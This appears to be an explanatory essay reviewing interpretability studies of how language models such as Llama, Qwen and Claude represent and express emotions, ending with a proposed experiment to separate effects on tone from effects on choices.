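If a model has separate components for tone, researchers should be able to find them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the components that make a model write emotionally, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B. They used 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and avoided emotional words in the descriptions. The model replied to each of the 480 versions in six emotions, following instructions such as "Always reply in anger."

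The researchers found a direction for each emotion at each layer much as Sofroniew and colleagues did, by subtracting the average over all the emotions. They then looked for the neurons that push the model's activations that way. The contribution of neuron *j* to emotion *e* is

*c*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ · *v*ₑ)

where *g*ⱼ is how active the neuron is, *w*ⱼ is the direction in which it pushes, and *v*ₑ is the emotion direction. A neuron scores highly if it is very active and pushes towards the emotion. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, don't allow such a simple calculation. The researchers switched them off one at a time and measured how much the activations moved away from the emotion.

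The emotion score depended mostly on a few neurons and attention heads. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the score, and switching off as many as 128 reduced it little further. Attention heads showed the same pattern. Switching off random neurons and heads had almost no effect, so general damage does not explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues built a circuit for each emotion from about ten components per attention or neuron stage in the model, taking more from the stages that most influenced the final emotion. The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many more attention heads (0.454).

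They then removed the emotional instruction and boosted the circuit directly. On a new test set of the same size (160 scenarios with three outcomes each), the replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering and about 99% for an explicit instruction. The largest improvement over steering was for surprise, which rose from 67.71% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to judge the replies by their tone and attitude, not by whether the events were good or bad, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand.

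So the circuits control expression very well, at least in two-sentence replies from a small model. None of the main experiments measured a decision. When the researchers switched components off, they measured the effect on the model's activations, not on its text. Their evidence that the circuits can produce emotional writing is therefore much stronger than their evidence that emotional writing depends on them.

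Wang and colleagues conclude that emotions in language models are not mere surface reflections of training data. The circuits show that emotional wording has an organised internal cause, but a model that only imitated angry prose would also need some internal machinery to do it, and that machinery might look the same. Soligo and colleagues found that calm training reduced Gemma's internal signs of distress as well as its distressed wording, but this doesn't rule out imitation either.

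When the researchers repeated the work on Qwen2.5 7B, steering succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotion. If so, post-training can hold tone steady as well as decisions. However, a plain instruction produced each emotion at least 84% of the time, so any resistance must be specific to steering. Comparing the model with its base version would help to show whether post-training is responsible.

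### Emotion that follows the text

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a different kind of evidence, a lasting emotional state that belongs to the Assistant. The emotion vectors they had already found mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current and upcoming words. For example, when a user was overexcited, the "calm" vector was almost inactive on the user's message and became active on Claude's measured reply.

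The model also represents the Assistant's emotions with the same vectors it uses for anyone else's. It has one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, pointing in quite different directions, for the other party's. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found nearly the same representations.

They also tried to find a lasting state directly. They wrote dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something unrelated, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. The classifier was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

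Tests on ordinary text weaken those results as evidence of a persistent mood. The passages that activated the classifier most had little recognisable emotion, and the activity was weak. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. They do not rule out a lasting state that their methods would miss, such as one stored in a form that the model uses only when it is relevant.

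A model can recover an emotion without keeping it active. In one test, a text described one person as calm and another as upset, then mentioned each of them again. At each new mention, the model's later layers reactivated that person's emotion. Because a language model can attend to earlier tokens, it has less use than a brain does for a mood that persists between mentions. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong requirement for an emotional state in such a system.

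Local tracking suggests that tone-only effects may result from timing rather than separate pathways. A model may represent anger strongly while it writes a furious sentence and hardly at all when it outputs the answer "B". Anger could then change the tone but not the decision, even if both depend on the same machinery. Researchers could test this by measuring the "angry" vector at the token just before the answer. If the vector was inactive there, an unchanged answer is little evidence of what anger would do to a decision.

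The evidence for the imitation account is mixed. A system that represents the user's anger, a fictional character's and the Assistant's in the same way looks more like an author than like someone who is angry. But the vectors also influence what the Assistant does, so they are more than a record of other people's feelings. Zare takes a middle position, that current models have a limited but genuine functional organisation of emotion, but not an emotional character that persists through time. That seems the fairest reading of the Claude results, although they come from one model and from researchers at the company that built it.

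### An experiment that could separate the accounts

In a better experiment, researchers would switch off the components behind emotional expression and score tone and choice in the same runs. They would need an open model, so that they could find the components, and choices that emotion is known to shift, such as gambles offered to a model in a state of induced fear. In every run, the model would pick an option and explain it in two sentences.

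Before testing any choices, the researchers would have to confirm that switching the components off removes the fear from the text, since Wang and colleagues checked only the activations. They would also need to switch off the same number of random components for comparison, and give the model some arithmetic to check that it still works. In half the runs, the model should choose before it explains. If the explanation always came first, a calmer explanation might itself lead to a calmer choice, and the researchers would mistake an effect of the words for a shared internal signal.

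Suppose fear makes the model gamble less and write anxiously when every component is on. Switching off the expression components could then have the following results.

| Tone | Choice | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes neutral | Still cautious | Separate pathways, at least in part |
| Becomes neutral | Returns to normal | A signal shared by tone and choice |
| Becomes neutral | Partly returns to normal | Pathways that overlap |
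| Stays anxious | Still cautious | None: these components were not needed for the tone |

The researchers could then find the components through which fear changes the choice and switch those off instead. If the model still wrote anxiously but gambled as usual, they would have produced a tone-only effect deliberately and would know its cause. Repeating the experiments on the base model would show whether post-training created the separation.

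This would show how tone and choice are connected, but not whether the fear is an imitation. If the choice shifts at all, imitation of style can't fully explain the result. The model could still be imitating a frightened person, or it could have an emotion-like state, since either would be expected to make it gamble less.

To distinguish imitation from separate pathways, researchers could have the model write lines for a terrified character in a story and, between lines, choose gambles on its own behalf. If the model is imitating whoever is speaking, the character should become cautious and the model's own choices should stay the same. A state that belonged to the model would be more likely to affect its own gambles. Frightening text in the context might also affect them, so the researchers would need a version in which the model reads the same lines without having written them.
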